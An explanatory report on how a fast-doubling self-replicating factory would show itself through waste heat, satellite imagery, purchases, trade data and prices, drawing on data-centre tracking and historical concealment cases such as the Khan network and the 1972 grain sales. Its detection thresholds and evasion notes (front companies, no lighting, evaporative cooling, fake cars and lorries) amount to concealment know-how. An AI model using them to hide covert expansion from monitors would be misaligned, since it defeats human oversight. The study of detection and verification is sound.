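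Copper could be harder to obtain than digging capacity. Mines produced about 18 million tonnes in 2018, judging from Nassar and colleagues' figures. The full-size factory would contain 340 million tonnes, nearly two decades of mining at that rate. If its last doubling took a year, it would need about nine times the 2018 output in that year.

These amounts depend heavily on the choice of materials. Our World in Data's *Rock-to-metal ratios of mined materials* gives only 7 tonnes of rock per tonne of aluminium and 3 per tonne of silicon. Replacing the copper with the same mass of aluminium would cut the rock per tonne of machinery from 19 tonnes to 9, although the motors would be bulkier. But tungsten, which hardens cutting tools, needs 1,081 tonnes of rock per tonne, and silver, used in electrical contacts, needs 22,378. Adding one kilogram of silver to each tonne of machinery would more than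 double the rock needed.

The amount of waste rock also depends on the mining method. *A Comprehensive dataset for Australian mine production 1799 to 2021* notes that waste rock can be several times the amount of ore in an open pit but is usually only a fraction of it in an underground mine. An underground mine still has to bring up the ore, and ore with a copper grade of 0.5 percent weighs 200 times as much as the copper in it.

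### Where the energy goes

Most of the energy a factory uses leaves it as heat. Cutting, grinding and moving things produce heat through friction, and hot metal releases heat as it cools. The main exception is the chemical energy stored in the metal when a furnace removes oxygen from the ore. For iron, this is about 7 MJ per kilogram, so if making a kilogram of iron machinery takes 50 MJ, about 43 MJ become heat. Aluminium stores more, about 31 MJ per kilogram, but takes far more energy to make.

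Some of this heat is released away from the factory. A coal or nuclear power station releases around two-thirds of its fuel's energy on site as heat and sends the rest to the factory as electricity. Solar panels mostly move heat, since the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat overall only if they are darker than the surface they cover. With either source, the factory still has to get rid of all the energy it uses.

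Waste heat becomes an engineering problem early on for a fast-growing factory. Suppose 1,024 tonnes of machinery stands on one hectare. If the machinery doubles every year, it gives off about 110 watts per square metre, a third of the sunlight reaching the Earth, averaged over the globe and round the clock. If it doubles every week, it gives off about 5,900 watts per square metre. Removing that heat by evaporation would take about 2,000 tonnes of water a day.

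### The trade-off between speed and visibility

Halving the doubling time doubles the power a factory uses at a given mass, so a faster-growing factory reaches any given power at a lower mass. With an embodied energy of 50 MJ per kilogram, a factory that doubles yearly reaches 100 megawatts at about 91,000 tonnes, one that doubles weekly at 1,700 tonnes, and one that doubles daily at 250 tonnes. A tonne of molecular replicators that doubled every 1,000 seconds would give off nearly 70 megawatts of heat at Freitas's figure of 100 MJ per kilogram.

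A factory that doubles weekly instead of yearly therefore becomes conspicuous 5.7 doublings sooner, whatever level of power use others can detect. Each remaining doubling also passes 52 times as fast, so this doesn't mean they have longer to respond.

Freitas made a similar argument about a more extreme case, often called "grey goo", in which tiny machines feed on living things and turn their carbon into more machines. In theory, the fastest could consume the biosphere in about three hours. But he calculated that to keep the Earth's average temperature at or below 27°C, their waste heat would start to limit them once they weighed 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 percent of all living matter. From then on their total power could not rise, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

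Freitas's best-known result is that replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, would take about 20 months. Faster ones would release more heat and be easier to find. He concluded that vigilant monitoring would give enough warning in every scenario he examined, and recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface.

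The figure of 20 months needs two corrections. In his table it is the length of only the last doubling. His rule is that the heat-limited phase takes about twice as long as the last doubling, so the whole phase would take more than three years. But the table allows 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter on Earth, although the last doubling would build only about a ninth of that mass in machines. Counting only the energy for those machines shortens the last doubling to just over two months and the heat-limited phase to between four and five months. The trade-off still holds after these corrections, but the time available could be a quarter of what he suggests.

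His analysis also covers solar-powered replicating dust, which would spread quickly without stored fuel and blot out the Sun in about two days. He took 1 percent of sunlight blocked as the limit for early detection by light meters, and complete darkness would follow three and a half hours after that point.

Readers objected soon after the paper appeared. Two mailing-list posts titled *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), by Yudkowsky and Lorrey, quote criticisms by another participant, Hal Finney. He thought the 20-month scenario made no sense because the replicators could not avoid discovery indefinitely and would do better to grow faster and run hotter. He also complained that Freitas gave the defenders very advanced machines but assumed the attackers were less efficient than green plants. Freitas's figures support the comparison with plants, which use about 38 MJ of sunlight to fix a kilogram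 of carbon. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether all the heat had to be released where it would limit the replicators.

An ordinary factory would have much less effect on the planet's temperature. By Freitas's heat-balance formula, the 980 terawatts from a 17-billion-tonne factory doubling weekly would eventually warm the Earth by about 0.4°C, not counting greenhouse gases. If the factory doubled daily, the warming would be nearly 3°C. The heat would be obvious around the factory long before the planet warmed that much.

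### What could weaken the link

A factory that used a tenth of the energy per kilogram could grow ten times as heavy, or 3.3 more doublings, before reaching a given power. Casting parts close to their final shape would save much of the energy spent on cutting, but any factory that starts from iron ore must supply at least the 7 MJ per kilogram that the metal stores. Reducing energy use from 50 MJ per kilogram to that limit would allow fewer than three more doublings.

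Molecular machines might release much less heat. Freitas cites Drexler's theoretical estimate of 0.1 MJ per kilogram for a process made almost entirely of reversible steps. At that level, even a factory that doubled every day would give off less heat per kilogram than a conventional one that doubled every year. But Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and the factory would still need a source for the energy stored in the product.

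Scrap would avoid both the mining and the energy needed to turn ore into metal. Melting steel takes only a little over 1 MJ per kilogram in principle, although furnaces use more. The supply of scrap would be ample for a long time. Hertwich and colleagues put the world's machinery and equipment at 5 billion tonnes, so a factory that had doubled 20 times would weigh only about a five-thousandth as much. After 30 doublings it would weigh more than a fifth as much, and other people's discarded machines could no longer supply its growth.

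The factory could also use existing buildings and power stations, which would reduce construction and release much of its waste heat where heat is already normal. If all its energy came as electricity, a one-gigawatt station could support about 900,000 tonnes of machinery doubling every year, but only about 17,000 tonnes doubling every week. Starting from one tonne, the factory would take nearly 20 doublings to reach the first limit and about 14 to reach the second. If it doubled weekly, it would need a second station a week after reaching that limit.

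## What satellites can see of industrial activity

Satellites can show a growing factory's lights, heat, exhaust gases, buildings and earthworks. Examining a site at a known address is fairly easy, but searching a whole country for an unreported site is much harder, because the analyst must tell it apart from a huge number of ordinary buildings. Recognising what a factory makes is a separate problem. Most of the work happens indoors, so a satellite could photograph a self-replicating factory every day without anyone realising that it was copying itself.

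The table gives approximate figures for civilian instruments. Military satellites may do better, but their owners keep the details secret.

| Instrument | What it measures | Pixel size | Time between views | Smallest source it shows well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIIRS day/night band | Light at night | 742 m | 1 day | A few outdoor lamps |
| VIIRS Nightfire | Very hot surfaces at night | About 750 m | 1 day | About 1 m² at 1,500°C |
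| Landsat 8 and 9 | Surface temperature | 100 m | 8 days | A warm site of about a hectare |
| ECOSTRESS | Surface temperature | 70 m | 1 to 5 days, irregular | A warm site of about a hectare |
| TROPOMI | Nitrogen dioxide and methane | 4 to 7 km | 1 day | A coal power station of a few hundred megawatts, or a methane leak of several tonnes an hour |
| OCO-3 | Carbon dioxide | About 2 km | Irregular | A large coal power station |
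| Sentinel-2 | Daylight images | 10 m | 5 days | A building or clearing tens of metres across |
| Planet's small satellites | Daylight images | 3 to 4 m | About 1 day | A small building |
| High-resolution commercial satellites | Daylight images | 0.3 to 0.5 m | On order | Vehicles and large cooling fans |
| Sentinel-1 | Radar reflections | 5 by 20 m | 6 to 12 days | A large building, or ground movement of millimetres |

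A factory that doubled every year would hardly change between consecutive views from most of these instruments. One that doubled every week would grow by 64 percent between consecutive Sentinel-2 images, and about 20-fold during a month of unbroken cloud.

### Light at night

The Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS) is a weather instrument that first flew on an American satellite in 2011. Its day/night band records faint light at about 1:30 in the morning. *Why VIIRS data are superior to DMSP for mapping nighttime lights* (Elvidge, Baugh and colleagues, 2013) compares it with the older DMSP military weather satellites. Each VIIRS pixel covers about a forty-fifth as much ground as a DMSP pixel, and city centres do not overload the sensor as they did on DMSP.

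The band can detect very faint light. Elvidge and colleagues give two values for its detection limit, which differ by a factor of ten. Even the higher one corresponds to only about 3.5 watts of light leaving a whole pixel, if the ground scatters light like a matte surface. In practice the limit is higher over snow, ice and dry lakebeds, because they reflect the faint natural glow of the night sky and clutter the image.

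Other sources of light can mislead analysts. The World Bank's *Introduction to nighttime light data* shows gas flares and farm fires in Africa alongside the cities. VIIRS can distinguish many of these from electric lights because fires also shine in a short-wave infrared band where electric lighting is invisible.

An automated factory needs no lighting, because robots can find their way with lasers, radar or touch. They could also work under lamps inside a closed building. The day/night band could detect some outdoor infrared lamps, since it extends slightly beyond visible light, to 0.9 micrometres, but an owner who knew this could easily choose a longer wavelength.

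Economists use night lights to estimate how much countries produce. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) averaged DMSP satellite readings over each country from 1992 to 2008 and compared their growth with official figures for national output. When lights grew by 10 percent, measured output typically grew by about 3 percent. They also estimated that a 10 percent rise in true output increased lights by slightly more than 10 percent.

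Random variation in the lights explains the difference between these two results. If lights respond one for one to output, but 10 percent more light predicts only 3 percent more output, then about 70 percent of the variation in the growth of lights comes from something other than output. The DMSP sensors contributed to this variation because they overloaded in bright places and their operators changed the sensitivity without recording it.

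Lights are therefore most useful where official statistics are poor. According to the working-paper version of *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, they add little in countries that already have good national accounts. For countries with the weakest statistics, Henderson and colleagues recommend giving lights and official figures roughly equal weight, which changes some growth estimates by up to three percentage points a year. They note that Chen and Nordhaus, who used a variant of the same method, gave lights less weight.

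Places with more economic output are brighter at night largely because people who earn more use more light in the evening, at home, in shops and on the roads. A secret factory, with no workers or customers, could add a great deal to a country's output without making it any brighter.

### Heat

Heat is harder to avoid. A 1,024-tonne factory that doubled in mass every year on one hectare, the size of a Landsat thermal pixel, would give off about 110 watts of heat per square metre. If each square metre loses 15 watts for every degree it warms, a reasonable figure for a light wind, the site would be about 7°C warmer than its surroundings.

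Landsat can easily measure a difference of 7°C, but it passes over in the morning, when dark roofs and car parks in the sun can be that much warmer than nearby fields. An analyst with older images of the site might notice the change, but someone searching a whole region would see many places just as warm. Night-time images remove most of the Sun's effect. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, passes over at varying hours and can provide some, but it doesn't cover high latitudes. The factory's heat would raise the average temperature across a pixel as large as the day/night band's by only about 0.13°C.

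If the same factory doubled every week and cooled itself by evaporating water, the vapour would carry away most of the heat without warming the roof. Its cooling towers might then be easier to find in an ordinary photograph than in a temperature map.

Sharper thermal images would help with this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points to HotSat-2, a commercial thermal-imaging satellite launched in March 2026 with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. According to the study, its images should show useful detail on buildings and cooling equipment, but testing this is left to future research.

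VIIRS Nightfire detects much hotter sources. It lists pixels that are bright at night at a wavelength of about 1.6 micrometres, where the rest of the scene is nearly black. By Planck's law, a surface at about 1,500°C emits some 20,000 times as much at this wavelength as one at 330°C. Nightfire is good at detecting gas flares and exposed furnaces, but it would miss a machine shop or a cooling tower. A roof can also hide a furnace from the satellite.

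Analysts can use repeated heat readings to judge whether a known plant is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that working data centres may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run constantly. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones to find out when a data centre has started work. At a steelworks, heat shows that the furnaces are on. Estimating steel output from that heat is less certain, because operators keep furnaces hot between batches and an enclosed furnace hides much of its heat.

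### Exhaust gases

TROPOMI, an instrument on the European satellite Sentinel-5P, maps nitrogen dioxide, which forms when fuel burns at high temperatures. The gas usually lasts only a few hours, so it stays close to its source. By combining many days of measurements with wind data, researchers can pick out individual power stations, especially isolated ones. Emissions from stations near a city are harder to separate from those of the city's traffic, and equipment that cleans a station's exhaust can remove most of the gas.

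The same instrument measures methane, so it could detect a large leak from a gas field or coal mine that supplied the factory. An owner who burned gas efficiently would release very little methane.

Carbon dioxide is harder to trace to its source because it stays in the air for centuries. Even a large power station usually raises the amount above a satellite pixel by less than 1 percent. Scientists have still tracked emissions from the Bełchatów coal power station in Poland, the largest in the European Union, using OCO-2 and its successor OCO-3, another instrument on the space station. Their estimates followed changes in the power plant's electricity output, but they had only about ten usable passes in about five years.

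A one-gigawatt coal power station running all year emits about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If producing each kilogram of metal causes roughly 6 kilograms of emissions, a factory that doubled yearly from a one-tonne seed would emit at that rate when it reached about 1.9 million tonnes, after 21 doublings. One that doubled weekly would do so at about 37,000 tonnes, after 15 doublings. Even then, the gas would come from mines, smelters and power stations that might be far apart. A factory that ran on solar or nuclear power would emit much less.

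Tanager-1, a satellite launched in 2024, has a finer resolution than TROPOMI, with pixels about 30 metres across, and can trace methane and carbon dioxide to individual facilities. It covers much less ground at a time, so its operators have to choose where to point it.

### Buildings and earthworks

Satellites probably show construction better than any other industrial activity. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024, five months before the owner, Khazna, announced the project, showed two construction yards with vehicles and materials. By 14 October, the day before the announcement, free Sentinel-2 images showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground within it.

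The images also contradicted Khazna's April 2025 report that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days before that report showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

The yards of May 2024 could have belonged to almost any large building. Analysts understood them in hindsight because they knew what was later built there, but the builders of a hidden factory would not announce what they were building.

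A mine would also be visible early. The 20,000 tonnes of rock moved during a one-tonne seed's first ten doublings would leave a pit 5 metres deep and about 40 metres on each side, or four Sentinel-2 pixels across. But quarries, farm ponds and building sites of that size are common. After 20 doublings, the pit would be 400 metres wide and would stand out in a region with no other mines.

Cloud blocks all these daylight images. Radar satellites such as Sentinel-1 work through cloud and at night because they send out their own microwaves. New metal buildings reflect microwaves strongly, so they show up when analysts compare one pass with the next. Small shifts in the timing of the returning waves also show whether the ground has risen or sunk by as little as a few millimetres, which can reveal slow subsidence over a mine.

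Radar can measure ground movement only if the surface otherwise stays much the same. Growing crops, snow or heavy digging change it so much that the radar waves from two passes no longer match. The mismatch can be a sign of construction, but ploughing a field has a similar effect.

### Measuring a known site

AI data centres are a good test of these methods in combination because they are large, they give off a lot of heat, and many people outside the companies want to know how powerful they are. Epoch AI estimates their power from their cooling equipment. Its researchers identify the type of equipment in high-resolution images, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' width. They convert these figures into cooling capacity with a model based on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, then adjust for heat from other equipment to estimate the power available to the computers.

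At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. At other sites, product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be between half and twice the estimate, although Epoch AI thinks about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

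Where another estimate was available, the model's results ranged from 77 to 118 percent of it. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same reference data. They made a larger error at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

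For judging how far a self-replicating factory had grown, a twofold error would matter little, since it amounts to a single doubling.

The Federation of American Scientists compared several kinds of evidence at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI's cooling method gave an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published expected capacity was 300. The local utility had said that one electrical substation would supply 150 megawatts, so the Federation inferred that a new one of similar size would supply about the same, which the utility's figures later supported. Photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at the site when its permits covered only 15.

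Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle as the largest site it tracked in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2, an xAI site, as the second largest, at about 946 megawatts. These figures are the power available to the computers, which may use less. A factory that started at one tonne and doubled yearly would need about as much power as Colossus 2 after nearly 20 years, when it weighed about 860,000 tonnes.

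Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the chillers of a large data centre are hard to hide. This is usually true, but standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Satellite images also give only indirect evidence of when a building starts operating. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows land clearing beginning in November 2021 and the first building operational by April 2024. Epoch AI chose the second date because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five. Rules like this come from watching ordinary builders, so they could be badly wrong for robots that fitted out a building in a week.

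### Finding an unknown site

Epoch AI finds most of the data centres it tracks through news reports, company announcements, databases and social media, then uses satellite images to confirm the location and study the site. After reports that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers found a large patch of cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They have also found sites by chance, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centres near one of Meta's in Ohio.

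This approach has expanded quickly. In November 2025, when 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* described the project, it covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered an estimated 44 percent, across 86 sites. The November 2026 estimate is 45 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent.

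The missing share doesn't measure how often a wide search would fail, because Epoch AI deliberately leaves out most older and smaller sites. It also warns that data centres under 100 megawatts are harder to find and could add up to a lot of computing power. The method can also work in countries that don't publish permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for its computers.

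The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find data centres from images alone. Even those of 50 to 100 megawatts or more might look too ordinary to spot unless analysts already knew where they were. The Federation puts the price of commercial images at roughly 15 dollars to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing all the world's land once would cost more than 2 billion dollars. Free Sentinel-2 images cover nearly all land, but their pixels are larger than the fans that identify a data centre.

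Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about large sites. They discuss a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It correctly identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies might be able to find smaller sites.

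A threshold near 10 megawatts has a physical basis, because large cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers is unusual on a building that small. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1-megawatt data centre has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

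Identifying data centres in a sample is also easier than finding one among all the world's buildings. A program that searched a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to check them to find a single secret factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats satellite and infrared images as most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. Distinctive targets are easier to find, such as the Chinese missile silos that private analysts found laid out in regular patterns in the desert.

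If 10 megawatts were also the threshold for a factory, one that doubled yearly would reach it at about 9,100 tonnes, after 13 doublings, and one that doubled weekly would reach it at about 175 tonnes, after seven or eight. With a threshold of 100 megawatts, each would have another 3.3 doublings. Data centres are only a rough guide to these thresholds. A factory that dug and smelted its own ore would produce pits, waste heaps and smoke that a data centre does not, but it would also look more like ordinary industry.

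All these thresholds assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner who tried to hide a data centre might succeed at 10 megawatts or even 100, though 100 would be difficult.

### Recognising what a factory makes

Analysts can usually tell a large data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Identifying its purpose is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and may have trouble telling data centres from other industrial buildings.

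A self-replicating factory would be harder still to identify, because nobody has built one and no reference images exist. It would probably look like a mine, a smelter, some workshops and a power station, all of which are familiar. Satellites might get their best view of its machines during construction. The Federation of American Scientists notes that before a data centre's roof goes on, images of its unfinished foundations can show where the rows of computers will go. Analysts would need an image taken in the right few weeks, or few hours if robots did the building.

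A lack of normal activity around a site could be a clue. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas for the AI company OpenAI, will need a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build. A site of similar size built without workers' cars, temporary housing or lights at night would be strange. So would a factory that took in ore and power for months but sent out no goods. Noticing either pattern would take repeated images, and an owner could disguise it by parking some cars outside or sending out empty lorries.

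The clearest sign would be growing numbers of the same workshops and furnaces. A site that doubled in size every year might not attract attention, since the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Weekly doubling would be unlike anything in ordinary industry. Two clear images taken a month apart would show that the site had grown about 20-fold, if somebody had a reason to compare them.

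## What purchases, trade statistics and prices reveal

A factory that cannot make all its own parts has to buy the rest, and each purchase leaves a record with the seller. Investigators can ask the makers of specialised parts who bought them, and can compare the exports one country reports with the imports its trading partner reports. They can also watch for unexplained price rises, because a big new buyer pushes prices up even if nobody knows who it is.

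How soon purchases, trade statistics and prices would reveal a growing factory depends on its share of the market for each thing it buys. Ten tonnes of copper is less than a millionth of a year's world supply, but one EUV chip-printing machine is about 1.5 percent of the yearly output of ASML, the only company that makes them.

### Tracing specialised parts

To trace purchases, investigators list the parts a suspected project needs, pick out those with few makers, and ask the makers about their customers. They then follow each delivery to its final user. This is easiest with large machines that the maker must help install. An EUV lithography machine takes months to assemble and install, so its maker, ASML, would almost certainly know where it was.

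Sellers' records can stay useful for decades. In December 2003 Libya admitted to a secret nuclear programme and said it had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate between 1978 and 1981. Documents from the two producers confirmed the total, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted all 6,367 drums, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). But the inspectors knew which companies to ask because Libya had already confessed.

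### The Khan network

Libya's other purchases show how much harder tracing is when the buyer hides. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a nuclear scientist, built a network to buy equipment for Pakistan's nuclear programme and later used it to sell to other countries. Libya ordered a plant from the network with 10,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says the network had to buy or make about a million parts. The CIA believed the price was $100 million, but Libyan officials told the agency they thought it was $200 million.

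Many of the parts came from a factory in Malaysia with about 30 permanent staff. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) describes one order worth about 13 million ringgit, or 3.4 million dollars at the time. The factory made 14 types of component from 300 tonnes of a grade of aluminium that needed no export licence, and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. They told the police that the network's Swiss consultant took back his drawings as each component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets.

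The police also showed photographs of the parts to Malaysia's nuclear experts, who could not say with confidence that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The police report clears the factory's managers, so it may overstate how innocent the work looked. Still, the experts' difficulty is plausible, because a metal ring or flange can fit many machines.

American and British intelligence learned in late September 2003 that a German ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The shipping company diverted it to Taranto in Italy, where officials searched it on 4 October and removed five containers. The ship's manifest did not list the cargo, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. RUSI writes that Western agencies already had informants inside the network, so the interception depended more on informants than on purchase records.

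Even with a tip-off, the search did not find all the centrifuge parts on the ship. The IAEA found that it had missed one container, according to the Arms Control Association. That container reached Libya in March 2004, according to the IAEA report quoted in Business Recorder.

The network had been supplying Libya for years before the 2003 seizure. The Los Angeles Times (2008) dates the deal to 1991 and says Libya had received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more by 1997. A factory that doubled every year would have grown 64-fold between 1997 and 2003.

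Investigators could reconstruct much of the trade afterwards. The Malaysian factory had kept delivery notes, and *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010) presents some of the paperwork of the company that sold the aluminium.

This kind of concealment would be harder to maintain for a self-replicating factory, because its orders would keep growing. Suppose bought parts make up 1 percent of its mass. At about 1,000 tonnes and doubling monthly, it would need about 10 tonnes of parts over the next month. If one front company could buy that much without attracting attention, the owner would need about 1,000 such companies ten months later, and each would involve more people who might reveal the factory.

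### Soviet titanium for American spy planes

A buyer who needs a modest amount of an ordinary material can stay hidden even from a hostile government. Around 1960, the CIA was developing the A-12 to spy on the Soviet Union. The plane was designed to fly at more than three times the speed of sound, which heats an aircraft's skin so much that the manufacturer, Lockheed, built most of the airframe from titanium. American supplies were short and the Soviet Union was a leading producer, so the CIA bought Soviet titanium through intermediaries and front companies. The Soviet sellers apparently never learned what it was for.

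There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much titanium the CIA bought. Lockheed built about 15 aircraft of this first type, each weighing around 25 tonnes empty, so the finished fleet contained less than 400 tonnes of titanium. The purchases may have been several times larger, because machining turned much of the metal into scrap. But the CIA could stop buying once it had enough for a small fleet, whereas a growing factory would have to keep placing larger orders.

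### Comparing what two countries report

When goods cross a border, the exporting country usually records what left and the importing country records what arrived. Analysts call the trading partner's figures "mirror statistics" and use them to look for smuggling, tax evasion and trade that one government has left out.

Suppose one country reports selling 800 million dollars' worth of machine tools to another, which reports buying only 600 million. Import figures normally include freight and insurance, which export figures leave out, so the second figure should be larger. The gap could mean that somebody concealed machines, but the machines could also have gone on to a third country, arrived after the end of the year, or been recorded under a different customs category.

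Transit ports cause many such gaps. The Malaysian parts went to Dubai, where the network put them on a ship to Libya, so Malaysia's figures would have shown only sales to the United Arab Emirates. The order was also too small for any analyst to find in national totals. It was worth 3.4 million dollars, about 0.003 percent of the roughly 100 billion dollars' worth of goods Malaysia exported each year at the time.

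Customs categories are too broad to reveal purchases of many specialised parts. Countries share a system of more than 5,000 categories, but it puts the high-precision reducers used in robot joints in the same category as ordinary gearboxes. Even if a factory bought a tenth of the world's precision reducers, the total trade recorded in that category might barely change.

Mirror statistics are therefore more useful for large quantities of simple goods. They work only if at least one of the two governments reports honestly, and they don't cover anything the owner buys domestically.

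### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

Prices can change before official figures appear, because traders act on what they know or suspect. A well-known example comes from Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, the United States was developing a new hydrogen bomb. RAND's economists wanted to know which metal it used as fuel, but the physicists refused to tell them.

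*The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) recounts how Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, used public information to identify the fuel in the hydrogen bomb. He used a government yearbook to see which companies produced lithium, beryllium, thorium and other candidates, then asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only Lithium Corporation of America's had risen sharply. Alchian circulated a memorandum naming lithium, and the head of RAND told him to withdraw it. The United States tested its first lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954.

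The memorandum no longer exists, so Newhard repeated the exercise with share prices from old newspapers.

| Date | Lithium Corporation share price |
|---|---|
| 2 January 1953 | $5.25 |
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 |
| 31 December 1953 | $5.13 |
| 26 February 1954, last trading day before the test | $8.88 |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.13 |
| 30 December 1954 | $28.75 |

The shares gained 461 percent in 1954, while shares in three producers of other candidate metals gained 61 to 64 percent. Newhard concludes that Alchian was right and that secret information had gradually reached the market.

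However, the prices do not match Alchian's account. He recalled the shares rising from two or three dollars in August to about 13 in December, before the test, but they did not reach 13 dollars until three weeks after it. Either he misremembered the prices or he wrote the memorandum later than he thought.

Lithium's role was also less secret than the story suggests. *Popular Science* had speculated about it in 1952, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb, so anyone buying the shares in February could already have read about it.

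Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, examined the company's share returns in the months before that article. He estimated its normal returns from January to July 1953 prices, then measured how far later returns departed from them. The gains above normal were statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December, apart from a dip at the end of November. But the result weakened when he ended the estimation period a month earlier. When he added prices from April to December 1954 to the estimate, the gains were generally insignificant until late March 1954.

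The company's profits are another possible explanation. On 30 November 1953 it reported earnings of 26 cents a share for the first nine months of the year, up from 3 cents a year earlier. Struby thinks people who knew about the results in advance may have bought shares. The two explanations could overlap, since government orders for lithium would have raised profits, but industry was also using more lithium in greases and ceramics.

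Alchian's method worked partly because the company was small and depended on one metal. Its sales in 1953 were only $2.3 million. Newhard left out DuPont, Westinghouse and Monsanto, which made other nuclear materials, because a bomb contract would hardly affect such large and varied businesses.

Alchian also knew that the bomb existed and had only a few metals to choose between, whereas someone looking for an unknown factory would have no short list of candidates. If an analyst applied Struby's test to 5,000 companies, about 125 would show unusually large gains by chance. If state-owned companies supplied a secret programme, there would be no share prices to study.

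### The Soviet grain purchases of 1972

Very large purchases can go unrecognised for weeks if each seller sees only part of them. In the summer of 1972 the Soviet Union faced a poor harvest and sent buyers to the United States. They negotiated separately with several grain companies, beginning with a large contract in early July. Each company had reason to keep its sale quiet, because it still had to buy much of the grain and news of the demand would raise the price.

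Within about a month, the Soviet buyers had arranged most of their purchases. They bought about 12 million tonnes of wheat, more than a quarter of that year's American crop, as well as maize and soybeans. The US government did not realise how much they were buying and kept subsidising wheat exports, which held the price to foreign buyers at roughly $1.65 a bushel. The price of wheat rose well above $2 by September and had more than doubled by the following summer, after the Soviet Union had secured its contracts.

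The buyers succeeded because they needed to keep the total secret for only a few weeks. The following year the United States began requiring exporters to report their foreign sales, and it now requires them to report especially large ones by the next working day. These rules would make such purchases much harder to repeat. For most industrial parts, however, nobody adds up orders that quickly, and a factory that doubled every week would grow 16-fold in a month.

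### When a factory would disturb the copper market

Copper shows how large a factory could become before its purchases stood out in a major market. Let *Q* be the world's yearly supply of a material, *s* the share of that supply at which a new buyer becomes noticeable, and *f* the material's share of the factory's mass. If *T* is the doubling time in years, the factory reaches the threshold at a mass of

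*M* = *sQT* / (*f* × ln 2).

The world's mines supply about 23 million tonnes of copper a year. Suppose 5 percent of the factory's mass is copper and outsiders notice a new buyer who takes 1 percent of supply, or 230,000 tonnes a year. If the factory doubles every year, it will be buying copper at that rate when its mass reaches about 6.6 million tonnes, during its 23rd doubling from one tonne. If it doubles every month, it will reach that rate at a mass of about 550,000 tonnes, just after its 19th doubling.

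The factory that doubles every year would still need more than 11 doublings, and so more than 11 years, to reach 17 billion tonnes. The one that doubles every month would need about 15 doublings, or about 15 months.

The result is not very sensitive to the amount of copper. With 2 percent copper instead of 5, each threshold would come about 1.3 doublings later. With a yearly supply of 18 million tonnes instead of 23 million, each would come about a third of a doubling earlier.

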